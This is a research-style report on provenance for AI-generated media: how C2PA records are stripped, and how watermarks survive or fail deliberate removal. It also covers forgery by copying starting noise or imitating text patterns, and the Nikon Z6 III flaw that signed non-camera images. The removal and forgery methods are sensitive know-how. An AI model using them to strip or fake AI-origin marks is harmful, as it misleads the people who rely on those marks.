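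A platform can read a record on arrival, show a label and then discard the record, so a label does not mean that the record survived. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original signals were gone. The signals that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can find, which include the SynthID watermark. TikTok consistently added its own C2PA record to files it had labeled, and some YouTube downloads contained one too. Someone who saves a labeled picture from X and posts it elsewhere will usually pass on no record.

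### What news readers receive

IPTC's Metawatch project measures the same loss on news sites. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), its crawler visits a list of publishers around the world each month and examines one lead image from each of up to 20 recent articles per publisher. It skips thumbnails and pictures further down the page.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that the July 2026 crawl found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent. Thirteen were valid. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one was attached to an image that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a CDN recompresses a file. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva two. None of the signers was a camera maker, although a file signed with Adobe's software could contain an earlier camera record.

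By November the share had more than doubled since July, to 0.54 percent, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). That is about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites.

The crawler collects only published files, so a missing record may have been stripped or may never have existed. Few photographers sign their pictures yet, which could explain much of the C2PA figure. Caption and credit metadata is a better guide to stripping, because photo agencies have long trained their staff to add it. Only 9.9 percent of the images in the November crawl had any, and the crawler found none for 377 of the 477 publishers.

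CDNs explain only part of this. In IPTC's CDN analysis, 7.4 percent of images served through Cloudflare and 4.8 percent served through Fastly had metadata, compared with 12.8 percent of images served without a CDN. The CDNs may strip metadata, or the publishers that use each service may differ. But 87 percent of images served without a CDN also had no metadata, so most of the missing metadata must have been lost earlier, if it was ever added.

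The problem has not eased with time. A 2018 study by the watermarking firm IMATAG found no embedded metadata in 80 percent of images on editorial sites. Metawatch's figure for September 2026 was 89.3 percent, even though lead images are the most likely to arrive from an agency with their credits intact. Social platforms were also removing metadata before C2PA existed. In a 2016 test by IPTC, only the portfolio site Behance kept all metadata, and many sites removed more than they had in 2013, according to Wetpixel (2016).

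### Three failures that look the same

When an AI picture appears without a label, the generator may never have added a record, software may have removed it along the way, or the platform may have received it but not displayed it. A different party is responsible in each case, and three audited files show how to tell the cases apart.

Rijsbosch and colleagues asked Luma's image model for a realistic picture of a person walking down a street. Before posting it they checked the file and found no AI signal in the metadata, no Content Credentials and no SynthID watermark, only a visible logo. TikTok and X left the picture unlabeled, but they had no record to lose. Only Luma could have supplied one. (Instagram labeled the picture anyway, perhaps by means of its own classifier.)

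Washington Post reporters confirmed that a Sora clip had a signed record before they posted it, but they could not find the record afterwards, so the platforms must have removed it.

In Indicator's March audit, Pinterest labeled pictures from OpenAI but not those from Google's Gemini, although the Gemini pictures reached Pinterest with C2PA records. According to IPTC, Google used a more complex form of C2PA statement, which Pinterest's software did not analyze. Updating that software would fix this problem. Platforms may also choose not to show what they read. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

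An upload test of this kind shows that the record arrived, but not that it survived in the copy viewers received. Metawatch provides an example of a record that survived delivery. According to IPTC (2026), the manifest in the lead image of IPTC's October article announcing the project passed through Amazon's CDN and was still readable when it reached the crawler. Readers using an ordinary browser would have seen no sign of it, because viewing such records requires an extension. The crawler also rated the manifest invalid, so a reader with the right extension might have seen a warning.

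LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid Content Credentials, and a viewer can click it to see the signer and the tool used. But LinkedIn strips the signed record from the picture it displays, so the viewer cannot check the signature independently and has to trust LinkedIn's reading of it.

Auditors who examine posts already in circulation usually cannot tell these failures apart. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and identified 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts. Only 14 of the deepfakes carried a platform's AI label. Outsiders have no original files to compare with the other 29, and some creators may have removed the marks on purpose.

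### What a missing record shows

Because records disappear so often, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly concludes that missing credentials leave a picture's origin unresolved. How much someone can infer from a missing record depends on coverage, the share of genuine files that still have their records when they reach the person checking.

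The earlier calculation showed that a missing record counts heavily against a photograph when coverage is 95 percent and hardly at all when it is 5 percent. Similarly, if 95 percent of one camera maker's files reach a newspaper with their records, an editor has good reason to doubt that an unsigned photograph came from that maker's camera. But the photograph could still be genuine, taken with an older camera from another maker.

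Coverage of 95 percent is hard to reach because losses compound at each step. Suppose every camera signs its photographs, which then pass through an agency, a publishing system, a CDN and a social platform. If each of the four preserves 90 percent of the records it receives, only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, survive. For 95 percent to survive, each would have to preserve about 98.7 percent.

The coverage figure must also be for the same kind of file as the one being checked. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026), a signing service for individual photographers, covers still images but not video. An editor therefore couldn't use high coverage of Sony's photographs to judge an unsigned video from the same camera.

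AI pictures lose their records as well, so a missing record is equally weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If *a* is the share of AI pictures that arrive with a record and *c* is the share of genuine ones that do, a missing record multiplies the odds of AI origin by

(1 − *a*)/(1 − *c*).

On a platform that strips all records, *a* and *c* are both zero and the odds stay the same, however many cameras and generators sign their output. If 60 percent of AI pictures keep their records and only 5 percent of photographs do, a missing record cuts the odds by more than half, making it evidence that the picture is a photograph. This could easily happen if AI companies adopt signing faster than camera makers do.

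### The reply that loss is a choice

Supporters of C2PA attribute most of these losses to platforms' priorities rather than technical limits. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt the standard immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest or explore it in other tools.

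The best evidence for this reply comes from organizations that have changed their practice. IMATAG found credits on none of USA Today's images in 2019, while Metawatch found them on 95 percent of the newspaper's lead images in September 2026, after similarly high results in three earlier crawls. Cloudflare, whose services support about a fifth of the web, has added a setting to its image service that preserves Content Credentials. Customers have to turn it on, as PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) notes, so many more sites could keep records than do.

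Other publishers have stopped keeping metadata. Across four Metawatch crawls in 2026, eighteen went from some metadata to none, while nine went from none to some. At the Washington Post, whose reporters had found eight platforms stripping a record, 31 percent of images had credits in 2019 and none did in 2026. Better settings also can't preserve the record in a screenshot. It can be recovered only through a watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored copy.

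The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but does not strictly require it. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that labels stay on content when people reshare it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms mostly don't attach such labels to the files people download.

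California goes further with AB 853, an amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users when it is available, and let them inspect it easily, according to LexBlog. That date was unchanged as of August 2026, according to the compliance software company OneTrust. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025), writing after the legislature passed the bill, describes duties to preserve the data as well as disclose it. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation.

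Amendments in September 2025 removed several of the platforms' duties from earlier drafts of the law, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis for the Senate. Platforms also have some choice in how they provide access to the data. For example, they can show it on a website or in another application, which a third party may run, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The duties apply to large platforms, so they may do little about a newspaper's own publishing software, where Metawatch found few records. Anyone could check whether platforms comply by repeating The Washington Post's test, which was to post a signed clip and then look for its record.

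## Do watermarks survive deliberate removal?

A good watermark usually survives the uploads and screenshots that destroy signed records, but most people who share pictures aren't trying to remove it. Theorists have proved that an attacker with certain abilities can remove any watermark, and also that some watermarks withstand a definite amount of damage. These results are compatible, and experiments give an idea of how hard removal is in practice.

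### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly reducing quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker.

The proof uses a function *Q*(*x*, *y*) that grades an answer *y* to a prompt *x* from 0 to 1. It assumes that the attacker can judge this grade. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes to an answer, that a reasonable share of these changes preserve its quality, and that a long series of such changes can lead to any other good answer.

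Under these assumptions, an attacker can almost always turn a watermarked answer *y* into an answer *y*′ in which the detector finds no watermark, with *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*). The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which watermarking method was used, and can use much weaker AI models than the one that wrote *y*.

The proof relies on the detector's false positive rate. Suppose that, for a randomly chosen key, the detector flags any given unmarked answer with a probability of at most 1 percent. After enough random changes, the attacker's answer no longer depends on the key, so the detector fails to flag it about 99 percent of the time, as with any other unmarked answer. The low false positive rate, which protects human authors, also guarantees that there are plenty of good unmarked answers for the attacker to find.

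The theorem shows that the attack is efficient in the mathematical sense, but not how many hours, dollars or skilled people it takes. It also assumes a perfect judge of quality. With an imperfect one, the attacker may have to accept a somewhat worse result.

An altered version can match the original's quality and still differ in content. A student may be happy with any essay that would earn the same grade, but someone spreading a fake photograph of a particular politician needs the face and scene to stay recognizable, so fewer altered versions are acceptable.

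The assumption about small changes fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a required format. But this doesn't help the defender, because a model cannot add a watermark when it has no choice of answer.

### What provable watermarks guarantee

Some of the strongest positive results are about secrecy. Puccetti describes a text watermark by Christ and colleagues that provably can't be detected without the key by anyone with realistic computing power, even after sending the model many prompts of their choice. This guarantees that users will notice no loss of quality compared with the original model, but an attacker can still remove a watermark without detecting it.

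Other results guarantee tolerance of errors. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it when some symbols are wrong. Christ and Gunn designed pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes that look random to anyone without the key. Fritz explains that the PRC watermark, named after these codes, applies them to images and inherits their tolerance of errors. Kuditipudi and colleagues reported reliable detection in passages as short as 35 tokens after random edits had replaced up to half the tokens, although this depended heavily on how much choice the model had.

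The green-word watermark described earlier shows why such guarantees don't contradict the theorem. Suppose 65 percent of a text's words are green, against 50 percent by chance, and someone replaces a share *r* of them with unmarked words. For a text of *T* words, the expected score is

*z* = 0.3(1 − *r*)√*T*.

The table shows how long the text must be to reach a *z* of 4. It doesn't include the damage each replacement does to the colors of neighboring words.

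| Share of words replaced | Words needed |
|---|---|
| None | 178 |
| 25% | 316 |
| 50% | 711 |
| 90% | 17,778 |
| 100% | No length is enough |

If a text is long enough, its watermark can survive the replacement of any fraction of the text short of the whole. Proofs of robustness apply only to a stated set of changes, while the theorem concerns an attacker who can make any change that preserves quality. Fritz therefore says robustness must be defined for a particular set of changes. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can resist limited attackers, and consider them useful for making cheating or misinformation harder.

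### Experiments with images

Ordinary AI editing provides a baseline for judging deliberate removal. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight watermarks that work through an image model's internal representation of a picture instead of its pixels. They used five AI editors to make changes such as swapping an object or altering the style, without targeting the watermark. They measured detection after these edits, and again after adding a single further distortion, such as compression or blur. The detectors' target false positive rate was 1 percent.

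| Watermark | Detected after an AI edit | Detected after a further distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG, T2S, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover the five editors at their main settings. Seven of the eight watermarks nearly always survived a single edit. After five edits in a row, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98 percent to 6 percent, while detection of five other watermarks stayed at 100 percent. For four of those five, however, the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures narrowed, so a watermark's signal can weaken even when its detection rate stays at 100 percent.

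Gaussian Shading survived editing better than PRC, although PRC has a proof of undetectability. Such a proof therefore doesn't mean that a watermark will survive editing better than its rivals. Fritz notes that Gaussian Shading makes a model's pictures less varied, because they all start from the same region of the model's internal space. PRC avoids this by choosing a new region for each picture.

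*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) put 32 watermarks through 34 tests, from compression to methods designed to remove watermarks, with detectors set to a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. No watermark survived every test. Many modern ones tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops, but changes to a picture's geometry were a common weakness, and rebuilding the picture with another AI model did the most damage.

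Watermarks added after generation were especially vulnerable to rebuilding, while some of those built into the generation process, including Gaussian Shading, held up much better. Lee and Cho cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that generative AI can remove any watermark that changes a finished image by only a small, bounded amount, which helps explain the difference. Keeping the change small also makes such a watermark invisible. StegaStamp, the most robust of the added watermarks that Abud and colleagues tested, was also among the more visible.

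Attackers face a similar trade-off between removing the watermark and preserving the picture. Abud and colleagues found that purpose-built removal methods handled this trade-off best, damaging watermarks heavily with relatively little visible change. Young and colleagues cite two studies, one by the winners of a 2024 removal competition, that achieved near-perfect removal with minimal loss of image or audio quality. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) concludes that watermarks survive standard editorial work, though determined attackers can weaken them.

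Google's survival rates for SynthID cover only ordinary edits, and SynthID is not among Lee and Cho's eight watermarks. Google adds SynthID to finished images. Abud and colleagues found this to be the more vulnerable approach, but their results are for other watermarks and so are only indirect evidence about SynthID.

### Experiments with sound and text

Results for audio watermarks vary widely. *MARC* (2026) reports reliably recovering a watermark's message from speech, dialogue and music after compression and attempts to overwrite it, while maintaining sound quality. *LambdaMark* (2026) argues that recent audio watermarks sacrifice robustness for fidelity, a weakness that removal attacks expose.

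*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) warns that even harmless changes can damage an audio watermark. Its results also show that a watermark can be weak before anyone alters the recording. On speech from the generator Spark-TTS, a baseline watermark had an average p-value (the probability of a signal at least that strong arising by chance) of about 2 in a billion. On speech from CosyVoice3, the average was 3.4 percent, too high for a detector that allows 1 percent false positives. The study's own watermark had a p-value far below 1 percent on both generators. Survival rates measured on one generator may therefore not apply to another. *VoxWatermark* (2026) provides an open dataset that could make audio tests easier to compare.

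Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on three text watermarks, using news passages written by Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model. The attack lowered the average *z*-scores from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three final averages are below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector would wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked texts, so even a detector with a threshold this low would usually have missed the watermark.

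To measure quality, they asked GPT-4 to compare the altered and original passages, scoring 1 for a strong preference for the altered version, −1 for a strong preference for the original and 0 otherwise. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. But these averages include only successful attacks, so they don't show how often attacks failed or how badly failed attacks damaged the text.

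In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada and colleagues re-examined the theorem. According to Puccetti, their systematic tests found that watermarks can resist the attack in practice. This doesn't refute the theorem, because real attackers may be poor judges of quality or unable to reach enough different good answers. Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to get better at both as AI models improve. Models have advanced a great deal since these tests, so the same watermarks may resist the attack less well now.

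Evidence on paraphrasing is also mixed. Young and colleagues consider all text watermarks vulnerable to it, whether a person or a program does the rewriting. But the inventors of the green-word watermark found that paraphrases often keep long enough stretches of the original to carry a signal. Both can be true, because a long essay can remain detectable after losing most of its marked phrases, while a short one may not.

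### The dilemma of public detectors

PolitiFact could check the Maduro picture because Google let the public use its detector. An attacker can use the same kind of tool to check whether a removal attempt worked. Without one, the attacker has to guess when to stop, and may leave part of the watermark in place or damage the content more than necessary. Young and colleagues also warn of "oracle attacks", in which someone infers how a watermark works from a detector's results.

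Keeping the detector private makes these attacks harder, but it also prevents most people from checking for the watermark. A private detector doesn't make a watermark strong in Zhang and colleagues' sense either, because the attacker in their theorem never uses a detector.

Young and colleagues advise companies to use several watermarks or keys, keep a replacement watermark ready in case attackers learn the current one, and use fingerprints as an additional check. With several watermarks or keys in use, an attacker who learns to defeat one watermark may still leave another intact. Adding watermarks on a user's own device makes them easier to reverse engineer, though secure hardware can help.

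These safeguards have limits. Each additional watermark alters the content further, and Young and colleagues note that detection errors increase if people mark the same file too many times. A replacement watermark protects only new content.

Companies can also restrict what a detector reveals. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of information, while a confidence score with 1,000 possible values can give almost ten bits. For passive detectors, Young and colleagues recommend hiding these scores, limiting the number of queries, and admitting only known partners so that attackers can't evade the limits by opening several accounts. The same reasoning applies to watermark detectors, but admitting only known partners would exclude most of the public. For images, Google and the EU code have both chosen public access instead.

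Cryptographers have explored a different solution, in which anyone could check a watermark with a public key but only the holder of a secret key could create one. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that such a scheme would exist if certain components did. These include a short description of an image that stays the same after permitted edits, and a watermark with room for both that description and a digital signature.

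Common digital signatures are hard to fit in a watermark because they take up several hundred bits, far more than SynthID's 136. Abud and colleagues tested a watermark with room for 1,024 bits, but it was no more robust than some smaller ones. Even a working scheme would guarantee survival only under the permitted edits, so the impossibility theorem would still apply.

### Judging "extraordinarily difficult to remove"

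California requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. No watermark has been shown to be permanent, and the theorem suggests that none can be if attackers have the abilities it assumes. Whether a watermark is extraordinarily difficult to remove depends on who is trying. The best watermarks in Lee and Cho's study might meet that standard against someone using an ordinary AI editor, but probably not against a specialist using the methods in the studies that Young and colleagues cite.

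Removing a watermark can also quickly become easier, because one skilled person can turn a removal method into a program that anybody can run. Young and colleagues cite a report that many tools for erasing the visible watermark on videos from OpenAI's Sora appeared online in October 2025. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but attackers can share software for that too.

A regulator could make the phrase testable by specifying the changes a mark must survive, the detector's false positive rate, the loss of quality that counts as a failed attack, and whether the attacker can use the detector. Otherwise, a company could meet the standard by choosing a favorable test. For example, at a false positive rate of 5 percent, a text with a *z*-score of 2 still counts as marked, but at 0.01 percent it would need about 3.7.

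Regulators also have to decide how much change a watermark should survive. In rating text methods, Puccetti treats replacing half the words in a passage of about 200 as a worst case, and suggests that such a threshold could help identify when AI's role has become merely assistive. Losing the watermark may be appropriate if a person has rewritten most of the text, but a word count can't distinguish that from a rewrite by another AI model.

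### The effort needed to lose each mark

The table compares how easily people can lose a signed record and a watermark.

| What happens to the content | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uploads a picture to a social platform | Usually lost | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Always lost | Often survives |
| Someone copies text out of a signed document | Lost | Survives if the passage is long enough |
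| Someone edits a picture with AI | No longer matches unless the editor signs a new record | Survived 99–100% of the time for seven of Lee and Cho's eight methods |
| A skilled attacker tries to remove the mark | Removed without any special skill | Often removed, at some cost in time, computing or quality |

Removing a signed record takes seconds, costs nothing and leaves the picture looking the same. Anyone can confirm that the record is gone by opening the file in a free validator. Removing a good watermark usually takes specialized software, and the attacker may not be able to tell whether it worked without access to the detector.

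This difference affects what investigators can infer from a missing mark. Suppose a provider's logs show that its service generated a picture with both an attached record and a watermark, and a copy found online has neither. The missing record is weak evidence of deliberate removal, because a platform could have stripped it automatically. The missing watermark is stronger evidence if the watermark normally survives that kind of sharing, although heavy editing for another purpose could also explain its absence.

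## False marks and contradictory evidence

A false mark can make people confidently wrong about where a picture came from, while a missing mark leaves them unsure. A fake camera record helps an AI picture pass as a photograph. A fake AI watermark can discredit a genuine photograph, or put the blame for harmful content on a company whose model didn't produce it.

A detector's good reputation makes a forged mark more convincing. The detector from the earlier example finds 95 percent of watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures, but that false positive rate doesn't include forged watermarks. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a photograph came from a generator that adds this watermark. If nobody forges watermarks, a positive result raises that chance to about 91 percent. If forgers have added the watermark to 1 percent of genuine photographs, a positive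 result raises it to only about 48 percent.

### A valid signature on a false photograph

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with C2PA records. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported eight days later that the feature, which Nikon described as a beta, would also sign pictures the camera had not taken.

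The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw in the Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6 III's memory card and blended it with a black frame. The Z6 III signed the result, although everything visible in it came from the other camera. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reports that he then converted a Gemini picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format. The camera signed that too, and an online validator accepted it.

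Horshack didn't have to break any cryptography. The signature correctly showed that a Z6 III had signed the file, but the record that the camera had taken the picture was false. C2PA's threat analysis distinguishes this misuse of a legitimate signing tool from stealing a key or tricking an authority into issuing one, neither of which Horshack needed to do.

A camera that works correctly can still sign a misleading picture. In C2PA's example, someone photographs a high-definition television, and the record is accurate but viewers may think they are seeing a real event. Sony offers a 3D check that partly defends against this by testing whether the subject was solid or a flat screen.

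### What revocation did to genuine photographs

Nikon suspended the service and later told its users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost the evidence attached to genuine work.

Nikon probably could not have spared the genuine pictures. A trusted time-stamp can keep signatures valid if they were made before a thief stole the key, but this flaw had existed from the first day, so genuine and false pictures had signatures from the same few weeks. Revocation is also permanent, as APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) points out, and signing an old picture again with a new certificate would not restore the lost proof.

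Revocation was also slow to stop the false pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available validators did not check for revocation by default, so Horshack's pictures still passed unless someone turned the check on. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate, so a forger could keep signing by not connecting.

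### When the record and the watermark disagree

Google adds a SynthID watermark to Gemini's pictures, so a watermark check might have shown that the pug picture was AI-generated, if the watermark survived the conversion. A validator that reads only signed records would not have detected it. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, Alexander Nemecek and colleagues examine this gap by sorting pictures according to whether they have a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark.

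| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What a checker knows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| No | Yes | AI was probably involved, but no record confirms or disputes it |
| Yes | No | Only what the manifest states |
| Yes | Yes | The two agree if the manifest discloses AI, and conflict if it doesn't |

To create the conflict, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with the open-weight model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They then signed copies with two manifests, an accurate one recording that an AI model had created the picture and a misleading one that recorded an edit in a photo program and omitted the field that discloses AI origin. Both had valid signatures. Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool, displayed the second version as human-edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognize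 the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate. A certificate from a trusted authority would remove that warning.

This conflict is possible because C2PA's rules do not require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture, and because neither check uses the other's result. It can arise even without dishonesty, as when someone crops an AI picture after a platform has stripped its original record.

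The researchers propose a joint check that reads both signals and flags any picture with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI. They tested it on seven sets of 500 pictures. One set had no marks, one had only the watermark, one had the watermark and the honest manifest, and four had the misleading manifest. In three of those four, the researchers had compressed the pictures, cropped them or simulated a screenshot before signing. The check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly.

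This was an easy test of the watermark. The detector counted a watermark as present if it read at least 75 percent of the 256 bits correctly, which is eight standard deviations above random guessing. Even after the edits, it always read at least 90 percent correctly. A weaker watermark would have gone undetected in some cases, leaving nothing to contradict the misleading manifests.

A more serious limit is that the test used only AI-generated pictures, so whenever the two signals conflicted, the manifest was the misleading one. The researchers call pictures with this conflict "authenticated fakes". But a forger could add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph and export it from an ordinary editing program, which would sign a new manifest. The joint check would call that photograph a fake as well, because it can reliably detect a contradiction but cannot identify which signal is wrong.

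Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require programs to check for existing watermarks before they sign. This would catch the careless crop, but each program would need access to many companies' detectors.

### Reversal attacks

Some attacks deceive people without using a false mark. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real, often by exploiting how people interpret a correct result.

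One version uses the trivial AI edit described earlier. A government that wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police beating a protester could use an AI editor to erase a cigarette end from the pavement, then point to the resulting watermark as evidence that the beating never happened. In another version, an official generates a similar picture, runs it through a detector that correctly identifies it as synthetic, and uses the result to cast doubt on the unedited original.

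Young and colleagues mainly propose showing viewers where the edits are, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. Someone who sees a highlighted patch of pavement can judge that the edit doesn't matter. The size of the highlighted area is a poor guide to an edit's importance, because swapping one face may change few pixels and sharpening the whole picture may change all of them, so the thumbnail is often more useful. The edit locations and the thumbnail both come from the manifest, which most platforms still remove.

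Showing edits does not help when the manifest is false. In another of their scenarios, an attacker generates a picture, removes its marks and signs a screen capture of it as a camera photograph, using a certificate stolen from someone's device. Only an up-to-date list of trusted signers can expose the false manifest, and only after someone discovers and reports the theft.

### Copying a watermark

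A forger can copy some watermarks from a single picture without knowing the secret key. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for methods that hide the watermark in the random noise an image generator starts from. To check a picture, the detector runs a generator backwards to recover the noise, then uses the key to look for the watermark. Anyone with a similar model can also recover the noise. The forger cannot read the watermark in it but can reuse it, either by generating a new picture from the same noise or by subtly altering a real photograph until the detector would recover that noise from it.

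An earlier defense, SemBind, tied the watermark to the picture's content. When forgers had the provider's own model, it still accepted up to 55 percent of altered photographs and 46.2 percent of newly generated forgeries. Wang and colleagues propose a different defense, which builds on watermarks that use only the signs (plus or minus) of the numbers in the starting noise. It stores a coded summary of the picture's content in the sizes of those numbers. If a forger takes the noise from a picture of a cat and uses it for a picture of a riot, the summary still describes the cat. The detector then reports a forgery, instead of just finding no valid watermark, and can identify which picture the forger copied. In the same tests, this defense accepted none of the altered photographs and at most 1.8 percent of the newly generated forgeries, while accepting at least 99 percent of genuine pictures.

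To forge a text watermark, an attacker usually collects many watermarked responses and trains another model to imitate their statistical pattern. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, found that up to 87 percent of attempts produced harmful text that the detector attributed to the provider. Their defense marks each response with one of several keys, chosen at random, and accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. An attacker who trains on responses marked with different keys tends to learn all the keys' patterns at once, and the detector treats a text that matches two or more keys as a forgery. With four keys, the attackers' success rate fell to as little as 1 percent.

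The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than that result. Suppose there are *r* keys and a forged text matches each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of matching exactly one is

*rp*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1).

With four keys and a *p* of 0.9, the attacker succeeds 0.4 percent of the time. A more cautious attacker who keeps *p* at 0.25 succeeds 42 percent of the time, the highest rate the formula allows for four keys. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can sort the responses by key.

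Both defenses also assume that the forger cannot use the detector. If the detector is public, a forger can keep adjusting a picture until it passes. Neither study tested SynthID, which Google adds to finished images rather than to the starting noise, so the forgery rates don't apply to it directly.

### Which is harder to forge

A properly protected signature is harder to forge than a watermark, because the forger must obtain a key or misuse a device that holds one. The victim's options after a forgery also differ between the two.

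| | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What a forger needs | A stolen key, a wrongly issued certificate or a flawed signing tool | For some methods, one watermarked picture or a large sample of text |
| Who gets the blame | The holder of the key | The company that runs the model |
| What the victim can do | Revoke the certificate | Change the key for new content |
| Cost to genuine content | Loses its proof if it shares the certificate | None, if the old key stays in use, but old forgeries pass too |

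Revoking a certificate does less damage when the certificate covers fewer pictures. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so an authority could in principle revoke the certificate for a single forgery and leave the owner's other photographs valid. This would not have solved Nikon's problem, because nobody could tell which of the signed pictures were false.

### What a court or newsroom can do

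Many signals that seem to conflict are compatible when read precisely. "Cropped in a photo editor" and "AI was involved" can both be true of the same image. A real contradiction arises when, for instance, a manifest describes an unedited camera photograph but the pixels contain an AI watermark. Either the camera record or the watermark must then be false, and neither the strength of the signature nor the detector's low error rate is enough to determine which.

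Checking tools can hide contradictions between a manifest and a watermark. In the procedure Young and colleagues propose, a validator that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash does not need to check the watermark. That is reasonable for pictures that Microsoft generates and signs in its own data centers, but a validator that skipped the watermark would miss every misleading manifest in Nemecek's experiment if it trusted the certificates. A newsroom should run both checks even when the first one succeeds.

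An investigator can then test each explanation separately. To test the signature, they can check whether anyone has revoked the certificate or reported a flaw in that camera model. The provider may be able to read an identifier from the watermark and compare it with its logs. A fingerprint match might also lead to an earlier version of the picture. A newspaper that still can't resolve the conflict can hold the picture or publish it with an explanation. A court has to decide, so it would be safer to ask the side relying on the picture for independent evidence than to trust one mark over the other.

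The same approach works for a genuine Z6 III photograph from September 2025. An editor can treat the picture as unsigned, since its revoked certificate isn't evidence of fakery. The photographer's raw file would once have been good supporting evidence, but Horshack's converter can turn any picture into a Nikon raw file. The frames taken just before and after, other people's pictures of the same event and the photographer's account would be harder to fake together.

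## Open-weight models and content that was never marked

Nemecek and colleagues made their test images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and the images had a watermark only because the researchers added one. Someone else running the same model could skip that step. A company that runs a model on its own servers decides whether to mark the outputs, but once it publishes the weights, each person who downloads them makes that decision for their own copy.

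Signed records are the harder of the two marks to keep. The software needs a secret key to sign a picture, and a company cannot put its key in a public download, because anyone could then sign anything in its name. The final EU code of practice, which the European Commission published in June 2026, requires signatories to keep their signing keys confidential except where the circumstances make that impossible, as when a model runs on the user's own machine.

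### Three places to add a watermark

A developer can add a watermark after the output is generated, add it while the output is being chosen, or build it into the model's weights. A separate program adds Google's image watermark to the finished picture. Text watermarks such as SynthID-Text are added during generation by the decoder, the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities.

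Neither attached provenance records nor watermarks added during generation are part of a model's weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that a person who downloads a model also chooses the decoder, and can use one without a watermarking step. Users can also avoid image watermarks such as Gaussian Shading, which survived AI editing very well in Lee and Cho's tests. These watermarks are embedded in the random noise that generation starts from, and the user's own software draws that noise.

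The third kind changes the model so that its ordinary output carries the mark. Fritz describes one such method for images, called Stable Signature. Its developers first train a network to extract a hidden string of bits from a picture. They then fine-tune the last part of the image model, which turns an internal representation into pixels, until every picture it generates contains the same string. Fritz notes that such methods often reduce image quality and lack theoretical guarantees.

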